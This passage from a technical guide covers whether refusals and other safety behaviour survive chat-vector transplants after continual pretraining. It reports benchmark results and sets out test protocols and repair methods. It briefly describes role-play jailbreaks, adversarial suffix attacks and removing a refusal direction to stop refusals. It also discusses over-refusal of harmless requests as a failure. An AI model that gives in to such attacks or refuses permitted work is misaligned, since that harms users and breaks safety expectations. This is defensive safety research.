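| End of stage 1 → end of stage 2 | 50 billion | 65.5 | 70.3 | 75.5 | 48 |
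| Middle → end of stage 2 | 25 billion | 65.5 | 77.1 | 75.5 | 116 |

The number of training tokens between two models is a poor guide to how well a vector will transfer from one to the other. Two of the transfers each spanned about 25 billion tokens. The one that included the change from general web text to a mixture with more science and mathematics kept little more than a third of the gain. The other stayed within that mixture and did slightly better than direct fine-tuning.

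The change in training text probably explains much of the difference. Continual pretraining in a new language or field usually begins with such a change, so the third and fourth rows are the closest parallels. They suggest that after tens of billions of tokens, a vector may keep only part of its effect on a demanding skill. It may keep more of its effect on instruction following than on mathematics, as it did when Lin and colleagues added the finished OLMo 2 chat model's vector to the checkpoint from the end of stage 1.

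In the CantoneseLLM v2 experiments, a repaired reasoning model did well on questions about Hong Kong, but a larger one sometimes failed to end its answers. A reasoning model writes much more before it finishes, so it has more chances to depart from the format.

A team planning a long run can add the vector to each saved checkpoint to see when the formats the team uses begin to fail. In the news experiment, the layout problem was already present at 100 million tokens, so the first check should come before then.

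## Whether refusal and values transfer

A repaired model can do well on every test of knowledge and instruction following and still help a user break into a bank account. Papers on transplants usually call this a matter of safety, but the word covers at least five behaviours:

- It refuses harmful requests.
- It doesn't produce toxic text. Given the first half of an insult, it finishes the sentence without abuse.
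- It is truthful, which in most tests means that it doesn't repeat popular misconceptions.
- It answers harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Researchers call a failure here over-refusal.
- It holds to its values under pressure, for example when a user insists, flatters it or asks it to play a villain.

Most tests of transplants measure refusal or toxic text. Nobody appears to have published a test of over-refusal, although a model that refused every request would score perfectly on refusing harmful ones and still be useless. The only test of transplants under pressure uses role-play prompts in Chinese.

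### Refusals in Traditional Chinese

Huang and colleagues ran the same safety test on their own Traditional Chinese versions of Llama 2 13B as on Chinese-LLaMA, using prompts from the Chinese benchmark Safety Prompts and GPT-3.5 as the judge. The table shows the percentage of the 200 answers in each category that were unsafe, with the chat vector at full strength. The last row is the average of the seven categories.

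| Category | Adapted base, fine-tuned | Adapted base, chat vector | Adapted base, fine-tuned, then chat vector | Chat model, continually pretrained and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 66.0 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 |
| Unfairness and discrimination | 24.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 11.5 |
| Crime | 37.5 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 14.5 |
| Physical harm | 1.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Mental health | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
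| Privacy and property | 15.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| Ethics | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| All | 21.4 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 7.9 |

The vector made the biggest difference where the fine-tuned model was least safe. It didn't help with physical harm, mental health or ethics, where the fine-tuned model already gave few unsafe answers. On physical harm, the model with the vector gave 11 unsafe answers and the fine-tuned model gave 3. That gap could be due to chance, since there are seven categories to compare.

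The transplant gave 62.6% of its answers in Chinese. Even if all 86 of its unsafe answers were among them, about 10% of its Chinese answers would have been unsafe, less than half the fine-tuned model's rate. The model that received both fine-tuning and the vector always answered in Chinese, and 3.4% of its answers were unsafe. This is the best available evidence that refusals Meta taught mainly in English can work in another language.

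In the published examples, the fine-tuned model answered a question in Chinese about how to obtain drugs by listing buying, manufacturing and other routes. The chat model given continual pretraining and fine-tuning suggested pharmacies, the black market and the internet. The model with only the chat vector added refused in English, and the model with both fine-tuning and the vector refused in Chinese.

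These results have two main weaknesses. Nobody checked GPT-3.5's judgements by hand, and the instructions it was given didn't ask about language or coherence, so it could count a refusal in English as safe. The researchers also didn't run the test on Meta's chat model or on the adapted base alone. The results therefore show that the vector did better than this particular fine-tuning, but not how much of the chat model's safety transferred.

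The group also tried 1,000 prompts that use role play to get around a model's refusals. The fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 46.6% of them and the transplant to 23.0%. Fine-tuning before adding the vector had made the model safer on ordinary prompts, but here it raised the transplant's rate of unsafe answers to 32.1%. With 1,000 prompts, that 9-point difference is too large to be chance. One possible reason is that fine-tuning made the model better at playing the role it was given. Another is that the transplant without fine-tuning may have answered more often in English, but the group doesn't report the language of these answers. The group also did not report testing the benchmark's five other kinds of attack.

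### Refusals in medicine and finance

Answer language is not a problem when the continued training uses English text from a specialist field. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, tested this case with two models that other researchers had built from the Llama 3 8B base, one for medicine and one for finance. Their method, MergeAlign, adds the weight changes from specialist training and from post-training to the base, which is the same sum as a full-strength transplant, with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the donor.

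The safety tests used two sets of harmful prompts: 659 red-team prompts, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers, and 3,021 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety benchmark. A separate classifier for each set labelled the answers safe or unsafe. Performance in each field was the average score on five tests of knowledge and skill. The comparison methods were preference training of the specialist models with ORPO, which needs pairs of better and worse answers, and spherical interpolation between each specialist and the chat model.

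| Model | Red-team, safe (%) | BeaverTails, safe (%) | Tests in the field (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B chat model | 98.8 | 99.3 | 58.1 (medicine), 70.8 (finance) |
| Medicine: specialist model | 29.7 | 67.8 | 61.4 |
| Medicine: preference training | 45.8 | 81.5 | 59.8 |
| Medicine: interpolation | 92.3 | 95.5 | 62.2 |
| Medicine: transplant | 98.3 | 99.7 | 61.3 |
| Finance: specialist model | 53.0 | 79.7 | 74.5 |
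| Finance: preference training | 49.6 | 83.7 | 74.1 |
| Finance: interpolation | 92.4 | 96.3 | 73.2 |
| Finance: transplant | 97.9 | 99.7 | 74.1 |

The transplants were about as safe as the donor. On the red-team prompts, the medical transplant gave 11 unsafe answers and the donor gave 8. When asked how to make a walkway slippery, the specialist model offered to list common ways, while the transplant warned that people could slip and fall.

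The averages for each field barely changed, but some individual scores changed much more. In finance, the score on ConvFinQA, a test of calculations from company reports over several questions, fell from 74.4 to 67.6. The score for judging the sentiment of financial news rose from 65.6 to 74.3.

The comparison with preference training is limited because Thakkar and colleagues trained a small adapter on 7,000 examples, whereas Meta used millions of human annotations for its chat model. Updating all the medical model's weights instead raised its share of safe answers on BeaverTails to 89.6%, and training the adapter on different preference data raised its result to 86.1%. A transplant therefore beats the preference training that a small team can afford, but it might not beat Meta's own post-training repeated on the specialist model.

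Refusals also seem to need most of the vector's strength. Interpolating with a weight of 0.7 on the chat model and 0.3 on the medical model is roughly a transplant with α at 0.7 and the pretraining shift at 0.3. The interpolated model gave safe answers to 88.5% of the red-team prompts, well below the full-strength transplant, even though it applied much less of the medical training. Thakkar and colleagues likewise found that both changes worked best at full strength.

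Adding a safe donor's vector doesn't make every adapted model safer. With donors from the Qwen2.5 series, a transplant made a code model safer and barely affected its programming, but it made Qwen2.5-Math 7B less safe and worse at mathematics. The group suggests that reasoning abilities are very sensitive to changes in the weights, but this doesn't explain the loss of safety. Randomly dropping half of the weight changes before adding them improved both safety and mathematics, but not enough to make the method work for the math model.

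The good results have three other limits. All the donors had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the Llama donor was almost perfectly safe on these tests. The prompts were general, so the results don't show whether the medical model would refuse to give dangerous medical advice. A model that refused everything would score 100% on both sets, so the evaluation also needed a test of harmless requests. The field tests are only a partial substitute, because their questions rarely sound dangerous.

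### When the donor itself doesn't refuse

A chat vector may bring few refusals to the target language even if its donor model refuses harmful prompts in English. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) translated harmful prompts and measured how often Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct complied with them.

| Language | Complied (%) |
|---|---|
| English | 4.9 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 |
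| Yoruba | 61.5 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 |
| Tajik | 92.0 |

Ivanova counts every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, so some of the Tajik answers counted as compliant may have been too confused to help anyone. If a team then improved the model's Tajik through continual pretraining, those answers could become useful, and the model would be more dangerous even though it refused just as often.

The pattern appears in more than one model. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 572 harmful prompts in each of 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

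| Model | Harmful prompts refused, high-resource languages (%) | Harmful prompts refused, low-resource languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 32.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 70.3 |
| Average | 87.9 | 43.9 |

The low-resource group consists of Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Chinese belongs to the high-resource group, so Huang and colleagues' results are weak evidence of what would happen in Amharic. Gemma's much smaller gap suggests that the choice of donor matters and that developers should compare donors in the target language.

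Aziz and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. For each prompt $x$, they recorded the model's internal activity $h(x)$ at the last token, in one of the middle layers. They averaged this activity over harmful prompts in the high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones, which gave a direction $v$. The score

$$s(x) = h(x)^\top v$$

is high when a prompt produces activity like that of the harmful prompts. When they removed this direction from the activity, refusals in the high-resource languages dropped to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the models evidently use it to refuse.

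In the low-resource languages, the score still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. In most languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. But the scores of harmful prompts had shifted downwards, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses, and the models often answered harmful requests despite having the information to identify them as harmful.

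This gives some hope for transplants. Continual pretraining in Amharic might make the activity from Amharic prompts more like that from English ones, and refusals learned in English could then begin to work. But it might also move the activity further from the patterns that post-training relied on. Measuring $s(x)$ for the same prompts before and after continual pretraining would show which happens, but nobody seems to have done this for a transplant. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) concludes from experiments with safety training that data in high-resource languages contains useful safety knowledge, but that this knowledge doesn't transfer reliably without some data in the target language.

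Zamir and colleagues write that their merge, which adds Gemma 3's chat vector to models for Chichewa and Māori, preserves Gemma's safety behaviour. If Gemma refuses less often in these languages than in English, preserving its behaviour also preserves that gap. They also removed toxic and harmful text from the data before continual pretraining, which may be just as useful because the model had less of it to learn from.

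### Toxic text

Toxicity tests usually give a model the start of a sentence and check whether its continuation is toxic. Huang and colleagues used about 2,200 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a little over half of them chosen because they are especially likely to draw out toxic text. They used GPT-4 to translate the openings into Chinese. Perspective API, an automatic service for rating comments, scored each output from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.5 or more as toxic.

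| Model | Chinese: average score | Chinese: toxic outputs (%) | English: average score | English: toxic outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted base | 0.16 | 8 | 0.32 | 15 |
| Adapted base, fine-tuned | 0.09 | 4 | not tested | not tested |
| Adapted base, chat vector | 0.07 | 1 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Chat model, continually pretrained | 0.11 | 4 | 0.11 | 3 |
| Chat model, continually pretrained and fine-tuned | 0.08 | 3 | not tested | not tested |

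(The paper prints the shares of toxic outputs as 0.08, 0.04 and so on under a percent sign. Next to these average scores, they only make sense as proportions.)

The toxicity test includes the adapted base, which the refusal test does not, so it isolates the effect of the vector. Adding the vector cut toxic outputs from 8% to 1% in Chinese and from 15% to 2% in English. Part of this drop may come from the change to a conversational style, because a chat model that receives half a sentence may ask what the user wants instead of finishing it, and that reply would count as non-toxic. The result is still reassuring for developers worried about unprompted abuse, but it provides little evidence about how the model handles requests for dangerous help.

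Yamaguchi and colleagues tested models with expanded vocabularies in seven languages, using translated versions of ToxiGen and ImplicitHate. These tests score the probabilities the model assigns to harmless and hateful sentences, not the text it writes. Higher scores are better, and the table averages them over the seven languages.

| Model | Qwen2.5 7B: ToxiGen | Qwen2.5 7B: ImplicitHate | Llama 3.1 8B: ToxiGen | Llama 3.1 8B: ImplicitHate |
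|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Chat model after training, no repair | 20 | 18 | 20 | 19 |
| Chat vector | 22 | 20 | 19 | 16 |
| ElChat | 16 | 15 | 15 | 13 |

The chat vector beat ElChat on both tests with both models. But the chat model without any repair did about as well as the chat vector, and slightly better with Llama, so most of the gain probably came from learning the languages. ElChat scores lower because it merges the trained model with the original chat model, which had the lowest scores. None of these scores measures refusal, and a score of 22 doesn't mean 22% of the model's answers are safe.

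### Truthfulness

Yamaguchi and colleagues also ran a translated version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With Qwen2.5, the model with the chat vector scored 56% on average, compared with 36% for the original chat model. With Llama 3.1, the model with the chat vector scored 25%, compared with 36% for the original chat model and 37% for ElChat.

The scores for individual languages make the apparently serious loss of truthfulness hard to trust. The Llama models with the chat vector scored 10% in Gujarati and 42% in Tamil. Llama chat models trained on the same text without new tokens scored 0% in Amharic and Tamil, and 94% in Sinhala. Truthfulness couldn't plausibly differ that much between languages. The models may have been choosing answers by their position or label, which would give very high or very low scores if the correct answers weren't spread evenly. A developer should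 shuffle the answers and see whether the score changes before concluding that a model has become less truthful.

English results are more encouraging for a model whose vocabulary was unchanged. After Jindal and colleagues added the chat weight difference to such a model, it scored higher on TruthfulQA than the original chat model.

A model can be truthful in this sense without being honest. It can correctly answer that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis and still claim to have checked a document it never opened. No published test seems to measure whether a transplant preserves honesty about what the model has done.

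### Harmless requests and values under pressure

Over-refusal is a realistic risk because a chat vector contains whatever the donor learned about refusing, including any excessive caution. Adding the vector at a higher strength to recover refusals would probably strengthen that caution too. Transplanted models score well on ordinary questions, so they don't refuse everything, but few of those questions sound dangerous enough to test for over-refusal.

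The donors that Aziz and colleagues tested refused an average of 9.8% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages. The true rate may be lower, because their automatic judge was more likely to mislabel an answer as a refusal than the reverse. Whether continual pretraining raises or lowers this rate is unknown.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests that the donor's training examples affect over-refusal. It compares models trained on different kinds of refusal, using XSTest and OKTest, two sets of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Models trained on refusals that gave only reasons, or on refusals tailored to the request, answered more of these prompts. Two donors with equal scores on harmful prompts could therefore pass on different amounts of over-refusal.

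There is even less evidence about whether values hold under pressure. Huang and colleagues tested one kind of pressure, role-play prompts within a single message. Users can also repeat a request over many turns, claim to be a doctor or a police officer, or insist that a correct answer is wrong. A model that always refuses a plain request the first time could still comply on the third attempt. Continual pretraining on single documents does not train a model to resist this pressure, and beyond a few published dialogues, there is little research on how a chat vector affects later turns.

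*Personality Vector* (2025) comes closest to testing whether character transfers. It adds weight changes that give a model a particular personality to a Korean version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then tests the result with a Korean personality questionnaire. This isn't a transplant in the sense used here, because the Korean model was already a chat model and the added vector was made for personality alone. The questionnaire also measures how the model describes itself, which may differ from how it behaves when a user pushes it.

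### How to test a transplant

To interpret the results, a developer needs to compare at least four models: the chat model used to compute the chat vector, the continually pretrained base model, that base model with the vector added, and a control made by fine-tuning the same base model on example answers. All four should receive the same prompts in English and in the target language.

| Comparison | What it shows |
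|---|---|
| Donor in English and in the target language | Gaps in refusal that existed before the transplant |
| Donor and transplant in English | How much of the donor's safety survived |
| Adapted base and transplant | What the chat vector added |
| Fine-tuned control and transplant | Whether the vector did better than training on examples |

The adapted base is a necessary control because a base model can refuse harmful prompts without being taught to. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *SafeEvo* that ordinary base models refused 15.6% of harmful prompts from BeaverTails for Mistral 7B, 35.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and 48.0% for Llama 3 8B. Thakkar and colleagues found that 70.9% of the Llama 3 8B base model's answers to BeaverTails were safe. If a transplant refuses half of the harmful prompts, the vector may have contributed very little.

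The test itself has six steps.

1. Collect harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and ordinary requests. Aziz and colleagues' set has 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each of 23 languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) provides safety data in ten African languages with English translations, and *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) extends a set of harmful questions to Chinese and Vietnamese. A fluent speaker should check any new translations.
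2. Add prompts that apply pressure: role play, false claims of authority, and conversations in which the user repeats a refused request in different words.
3. Run every model with the same generation settings. Use the donor's template for the donor and the transplant, and the control's own template for the control. Try the adapted base both with the donor's template and with a plain question-and-answer layout.
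4. Record the language of each answer and whether it is coherent. Then label what the model did. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) separates direct answers, direct refusals, and indirect refusals, which offer an alternative without answering. For harmful prompts, also record whether the answer would actually help someone do harm.
5. Have people who speak the target language check a sample of the automatic labels. In Aziz and colleagues' check of 600 answers, the judge agreed with people 92.5% of the time. Count the cases in which the judge fails to give a label, as *AfriGuard* does, because a judge may itself refuse to read a harmful answer.
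6. Compare over-refusal between models that refuse about the same share of harmful prompts. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) uses this rule so that no method can win simply by refusing more. For a transplant, a developer can vary α until its refusal rate is close to the control's.

Measuring coherence matters most for languages the donor barely knows. Suppose a donor gives 60 confused answers, 30 refusals and 10 harmful answers to 100 Tajik prompts, and the transplant gives 5 confused answers, 55 refusals and 40 harmful ones. Reporting only the refusal rate would make the transplant look safer, even though it gives four times as many harmful answers.

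### How many prompts are enough

Unsafe answers are rare in a good model, so small tests give very uncertain rates. If a share $p$ of $n$ answers is unsafe, a common approximation for the 95% confidence interval is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

With 5 unsafe answers out of 200, $p$ is 2.5% and the interval runs from about 1% to 6%. Finding no unsafe answers doesn't prove that a model is safe either, because a model that answers 1.5% of harmful prompts unsafely has about a 5% chance of giving no unsafe answers to 200 of them.

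In Huang and colleagues' test, the share of unsafe answers to insult prompts fell from 66.0% to 13.5%, far more than chance would explain. It fell further, to 7.5%, when the model was also fine-tuned, but that difference, 15 unsafe answers instead of 27, is of borderline statistical significance.

The interval reflects only the random variation from sampling prompts and doesn't include the judge's errors. Suppose a judge misses 10% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. A model with a true unsafe rate of 1% would appear to have a rate of 2.9%, and most of the flagged answers would be safe. When rates are this low, a person should read every flagged answer and a sample of the rest.

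Comparing two models is more sensitive when both get the same prompts, because only the prompts on which they differ matter. Suppose the donor refuses 20 harmful prompts that the transplant answers, and the transplant refuses 5 that the donor answers. If the two models were equally likely to refuse, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 4 times in 1,000.

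## What to do when the transplant falls short

A repaired model may still refuse too rarely, break formats or answer in the wrong language, even with the right template and a well-chosen strength. The remedies available depend on whether the developer has only the existing weights, a set of example answers, safety data, or enough compute to train again. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on chat models damaged by fine-tuning, and only a few after continual pretraining, which usually changes the weights much more.

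### With no data: mixing in the chat model

The simplest remedy is interpolation, a weighted average of the damaged model and the original chat model:

$$\theta_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{chat}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{damaged}},$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the damaged model's share. Adding a chat vector leaves the pretraining shift at full strength. Interpolation pulls every weight part of the way back to the chat model, so it also removes some of what continual pretraining taught.

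If the damaged model is an adapted base without a chat vector, the result contains only part of each change, like the plain average of the two models. If it is a transplant of strength $\alpha$, the result is

$$\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\delta + (1-\lambda+\lambda\alpha)\,\tau.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, interpolating keeps the chat vector at full strength and shrinks only the pretraining shift. This is the same as lowering β, so a developer who has already swept β gains nothing from it. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, the chat vector's coefficient rises to 0.6 and the shift's falls to 0.8. Interpolation is most useful when the damaged model is a chat model that someone trained further, because it then needs no base model. ElChat includes such a merge for that reason.

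In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B on reasoning, medical advice, code and tool calls. Every run made the models answer more harmful requests. They then merged each fine-tuned model with its original at nine values of $\lambda$, from 0.1 to 0.9. This often brought the rate of harmful answers close to the original's, while the merged models did at least as well on the new task as the fine-tuned ones. For Llama 3, merging also brought the IFEval score nearly back to its original level. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of restraining training, helped only slightly.

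Farn and colleagues fine-tuned lightly, using small adapters and at most about 4,000 examples per run, so the models stayed close to their originals. They did not test other languages or attacks meant to bypass refusals. They chose $\lambda$ using only the score on the new task, so a developer who also measures refusals may find a safer setting. In Thakkar and colleagues' medical and financial models, interpolation restored fewer refusals than MergeAlign, which adds the whole chat vector.

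### With no data: strengthening the refusal direction

A refusal direction is the difference between a chat model's average internal activity on harmful prompts and its average on harmless ones. Each layer and token position gives a candidate direction. The developer keeps one that stops refusals when removed from the activity on harmful prompts and causes them when added to the activity on harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues used refusal directions to study refusals in different languages.

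Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, turned this into a repair called SPECTRA. They take the direction $r$ from the original chat model and edit one or two weight matrices in a single layer of the damaged model. First they run harmful prompts through the damaged model and find the output directions that these prompts use most. If $\Pi$ is the projection onto those directions, the matrix $W$ becomes

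$$W' = W + c\,r r^\top \Pi W,$$

where $c$ sets the size of the edit. An output that used to be $h = Wx$ is now

$$h' = h + c\,(r^\top \Pi h)\,r.$$

The number in brackets measures how much of the refusal direction the output already contains, counting only the part typical of harmful prompts. On a harmful prompt it should be large, and the edit pushes the activity further towards refusal. On a harmless prompt it should be near zero, and the edit changes little. Because the edit only amplifies this signal, it can't replace the signal if the damaged model no longer produces it.

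The group tested SPECTRA on five public models that other developers had trained from chat models. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded before and after the edit. In the suffix attack, a program searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply. The last column shows the change in refusals of 1,000 ordinary instructions.

| Model | Plain requests | With attack suffix | Harmful requests in the field | False refusals (points) |
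|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 28.8 → 11.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 17.0 → 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, finance | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 8.5 → 7.0 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 71.8 → 7.0 | +1.3 |

Refusals returned almost completely in the Gemma models. The Llama models had never stopped refusing plain requests, and the suffix attack still worked on two of them more than 40% of the time. The Llama finance model's improvement on finance requests was two prompts out of 142.

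SPECTRA has little effect on harmless requests. It raised false refusals by an average of 0.2 points, compared with 94 for an older method that adds the refusal direction to the model's activations on every prompt. But the test used ordinary instructions, which rarely sound dangerous, so it could miss a rise in over-refusal. The edit also lowered the Gemma finance model's score on a test of yes-or-no questions by 5 points, and scores on longer conversations rose for some models and fell for others.

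A developer should keep the original chat model for this repair. In a simplified edit without $\Pi$, the original model's refusal direction cut the suffix attack's success rate on the medical Llama from 31% to 4%, while the damaged model's direction cut it only to 25%.

SPECTRA needs no training, and finding the direction takes 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts, which are easy to get in English. But Chhabra and colleagues had to tune the size of the edit and the number of directions in $\Pi$ separately for each model. They tested five models, none of which is a transplant. They describe all five as fine-tuned, although the law and finance versions of Llama 2 come from a project that taught models a field through reading comprehension, which may be closer to continual pretraining. The edit looks most promising for languages in which harmful prompts still produce the right activity but too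 weakly to cause a refusal, as Aziz and colleagues found in Amharic and Yoruba. A developer who tries it there should include prompts in that language when computing $\Pi$.

### With instruction data

The fix that worked best for Huang and colleagues was to fine-tune the adapted base on example answers in the target language, then add half the chat vector. *Soro*, the Tajik model, shows what a similar method requires for a language with little data online.

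The team trained Gemma 3 on 1.9 billion tokens of Tajik, using adapters. On eight H200 graphics processors, this took about 38 hours for the 12-billion-parameter model and 48 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then wrote 40,000 example answers in the style of a teacher, based on Tajik school textbooks, encyclopedia articles and similar material. Native speakers checked several hundred of them and found few defects. Fine-tuning on these examples took 14 to 16 hours on a single processor. Finally, the team mixed the result with Google's chat model in shares from 5% to 90%.

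| Average on six Tajik tests (%) | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chat model | 50.4 | 55.8 |
| After continual pretraining and fine-tuning | 56.4 | 62.3 |
| Mixed with 20% of Google's chat model | 58.2 | 63.8 |

If $\sigma$ is the change from fine-tuning, the final model is $\theta_{\text{base}} + 0.8(\delta + \sigma) + 0.2\tau$. Most of the improvement came before the mixing, which added less than two points. The team chose the 20% share using the same tests it reports, which slightly inflates the result.

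Adding a chat vector at a fifth of its strength probably restores few refusals, given how many Chinese-LLaMA lost at half strength, and the six multiple-choice tests don't measure refusals. About 100 schools already use the model, and the team filters its output there for sexual content, self-harm, hate and harassment. A filter is a sensible addition to any model with weak refusals, as long as someone has checked that the filter works in the target language.

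GIFT, the method of Ruan and colleagues, addresses a different problem: example answers can teach a skill and at the same time change the weights in ways that combine badly with the chat model. Before training, the chat model reads every example answer and gives a probability $q_t$ for each token. The developer then trains an adapter on the base model with the loss

$$\sum_t q_t \,\bigl(-\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr),$$

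where $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ the token at position $t$ of the answer. Finally, the developer adds the adapter to the chat model.

Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and another 0.02. Their ordinary losses are 0.69 and 3.91, so the unlikely token supplies 85% of the total. If the chat model gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, multiplying each loss by the chat model's probability reduces the losses to 0.62 and 0.20, and the unlikely token's share falls to 24%. The weighting shifts training toward tokens that the chat model would also have written and away from quirks of wording.

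The group trained on 2,000 mathematics examples and, separately, 10,000 medical ones. The scores are averages over several tests in each subject.

| Model | Llama 3.1 8B, maths | Qwen2.5 7B, maths | Llama 3.1 8B, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.8 | 41.3 | 62.6 |
| Chat model, fine-tuned directly | 8.9 | 21.2 | 57.3 |
| Adapter from the base model, no weighting | 18.0 | 38.0 | 65.1 |
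| GIFT | 22.0 | 42.9 | 68.8 |

Fine-tuning the chat model directly lowered its mathematics scores sharply, partly because the tests sampled answers at random, which exposes any loss of stability. Qwen2.5 scored 41.0 when the group weighted the tokens by the base model's probabilities, so the gain over the original depended on using the chat model's probabilities. IFEval scores rose by about one point for both models, which could be chance but rules out a large loss. Computing the probabilities for 2,000 examples took just over two minutes on one consumer graphics card.

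Ruan and colleagues tested GIFT on subjects the models already partly knew. They did not test it after continual pretraining or measure refusal. A developer with a transplant could train the adapter on the adapted base, weight the tokens by the repaired model's probabilities, and then add the adapter to the repaired model. Using the original chat model's probabilities would be a mistake for a new language such as Tajik, because that model gives most Tajik words low probabilities and the weighting would suppress the tokens the adapter needs to learn.

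### With safety data

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggested that refusals written for each prompt tend to last longer than stock refusals. To produce them with their method, NEST, they asked a chat model to analyse how and why a request is harmful, and used the reply as the training example. Chat models often give a stock refusal even then, so the group first used two light jailbreaking steps to prevent this. They also removed empty or malformed replies and read samples from each category of harm.

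A simpler alternative is to use the chat model's normal replies to harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers for both methods after safety training, and then again after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless examples.

| Model | Chat model's normal replies | NEST replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37.7 → 68.7 | 35.1 → 60.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.3 → 73.2 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.5 → 63.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |

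NEST did better everywhere, but after the harmless fine-tuning it led by only 3 to 8 points, and every model gave harmful answers to more than half of the prompts. The order of training therefore matters more than the wording, so a developer should put the safety examples in the last stage or repeat them there.

A tailored reply can also discuss a request at length and give away usable harmful details. Llama's answers contained such details 20.8% of the time with NEST, 23.5% with fixed refusals and 27.5% for an uncensored baseline, so the benefit looks smaller on this separate measure. Over-refusal was about the same with NEST as with fixed refusals.

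The extra work is modest, because Zhang and colleagues used only 1,000 harmful prompts. If the donor writes poorly in the target language, the developer would need another model or human writers for the replies. Zhang and colleagues also applied the idea to preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. After later fine-tuning, the three models they tried gave harmful answers 2 to 4 points less often than when trained on ordinary pairs. They did not test either version after continual pretraining.

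Another option is to take safety from a different model by on-policy distillation. The student, which is the model under repair, writes an answer to a prompt. The teacher reads that answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. If the student gives token $v$ at position $l$ a probability of $p_l(v)$ and the teacher gives it $q_l(v)$, the loss is

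$$\sum_l \sum_v p_l(v)\,\log\frac{p_l(v)}{q_l(v)}.$$

Because the student wrote the text, the teacher corrects it where the student's mistakes begin. A student trained only to copy the teacher's answers gets no examples of how to recover from its own bad openings.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used SafeLM-1.7B as the teacher. Before pretraining, its developers rewrote unsafe web pages or replaced them with refusals and educational articles. The table shows the average success rate of harmful prompts on four tests, before and after ordinary fine-tuning of the students on school mathematics.

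| Student | Ordinary safety post-training (%) | Distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 2.6 → 14.2 | 0.2 → 5.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.6 → 18.7 | 1.7 → 11.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5 → 16.7 | 0.4 → 11.9 |

Both methods produced safe models at first, but the students' refusals survived later training better. This advantage was smaller for the Llama students, whose tokenizers differ from the teacher's, so the researchers had to match up stretches of text before comparing probabilities. When 10% of the later training examples were harmful, the SmolLM2 student did only a little better than the model given ordinary post-training, and at 20% the advantage was gone.

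Distilling from the donor chat model might restore a transplanted model's refusals but probably wouldn't make them last. A team would naturally choose it as the teacher because they already have it and it usually shares the student's tokenizer. But with a teacher that had received only ordinary safety post-training, the SmolLM2 student started at 1.8% and rose to 15.8% after the mathematics training, slightly worse than with no distillation.

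Distillation takes more data and compute than the other safety remedies. It needs prompts from the teacher's safety pretraining, plus general instruction data to preserve the student's abilities, and both models have to run during training. The teacher must also be able to handle the target language. Shang and colleagues tested the method only with later fine-tuning, and their chat models got this kind of safety only from SafeLM.

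### With compute for more training

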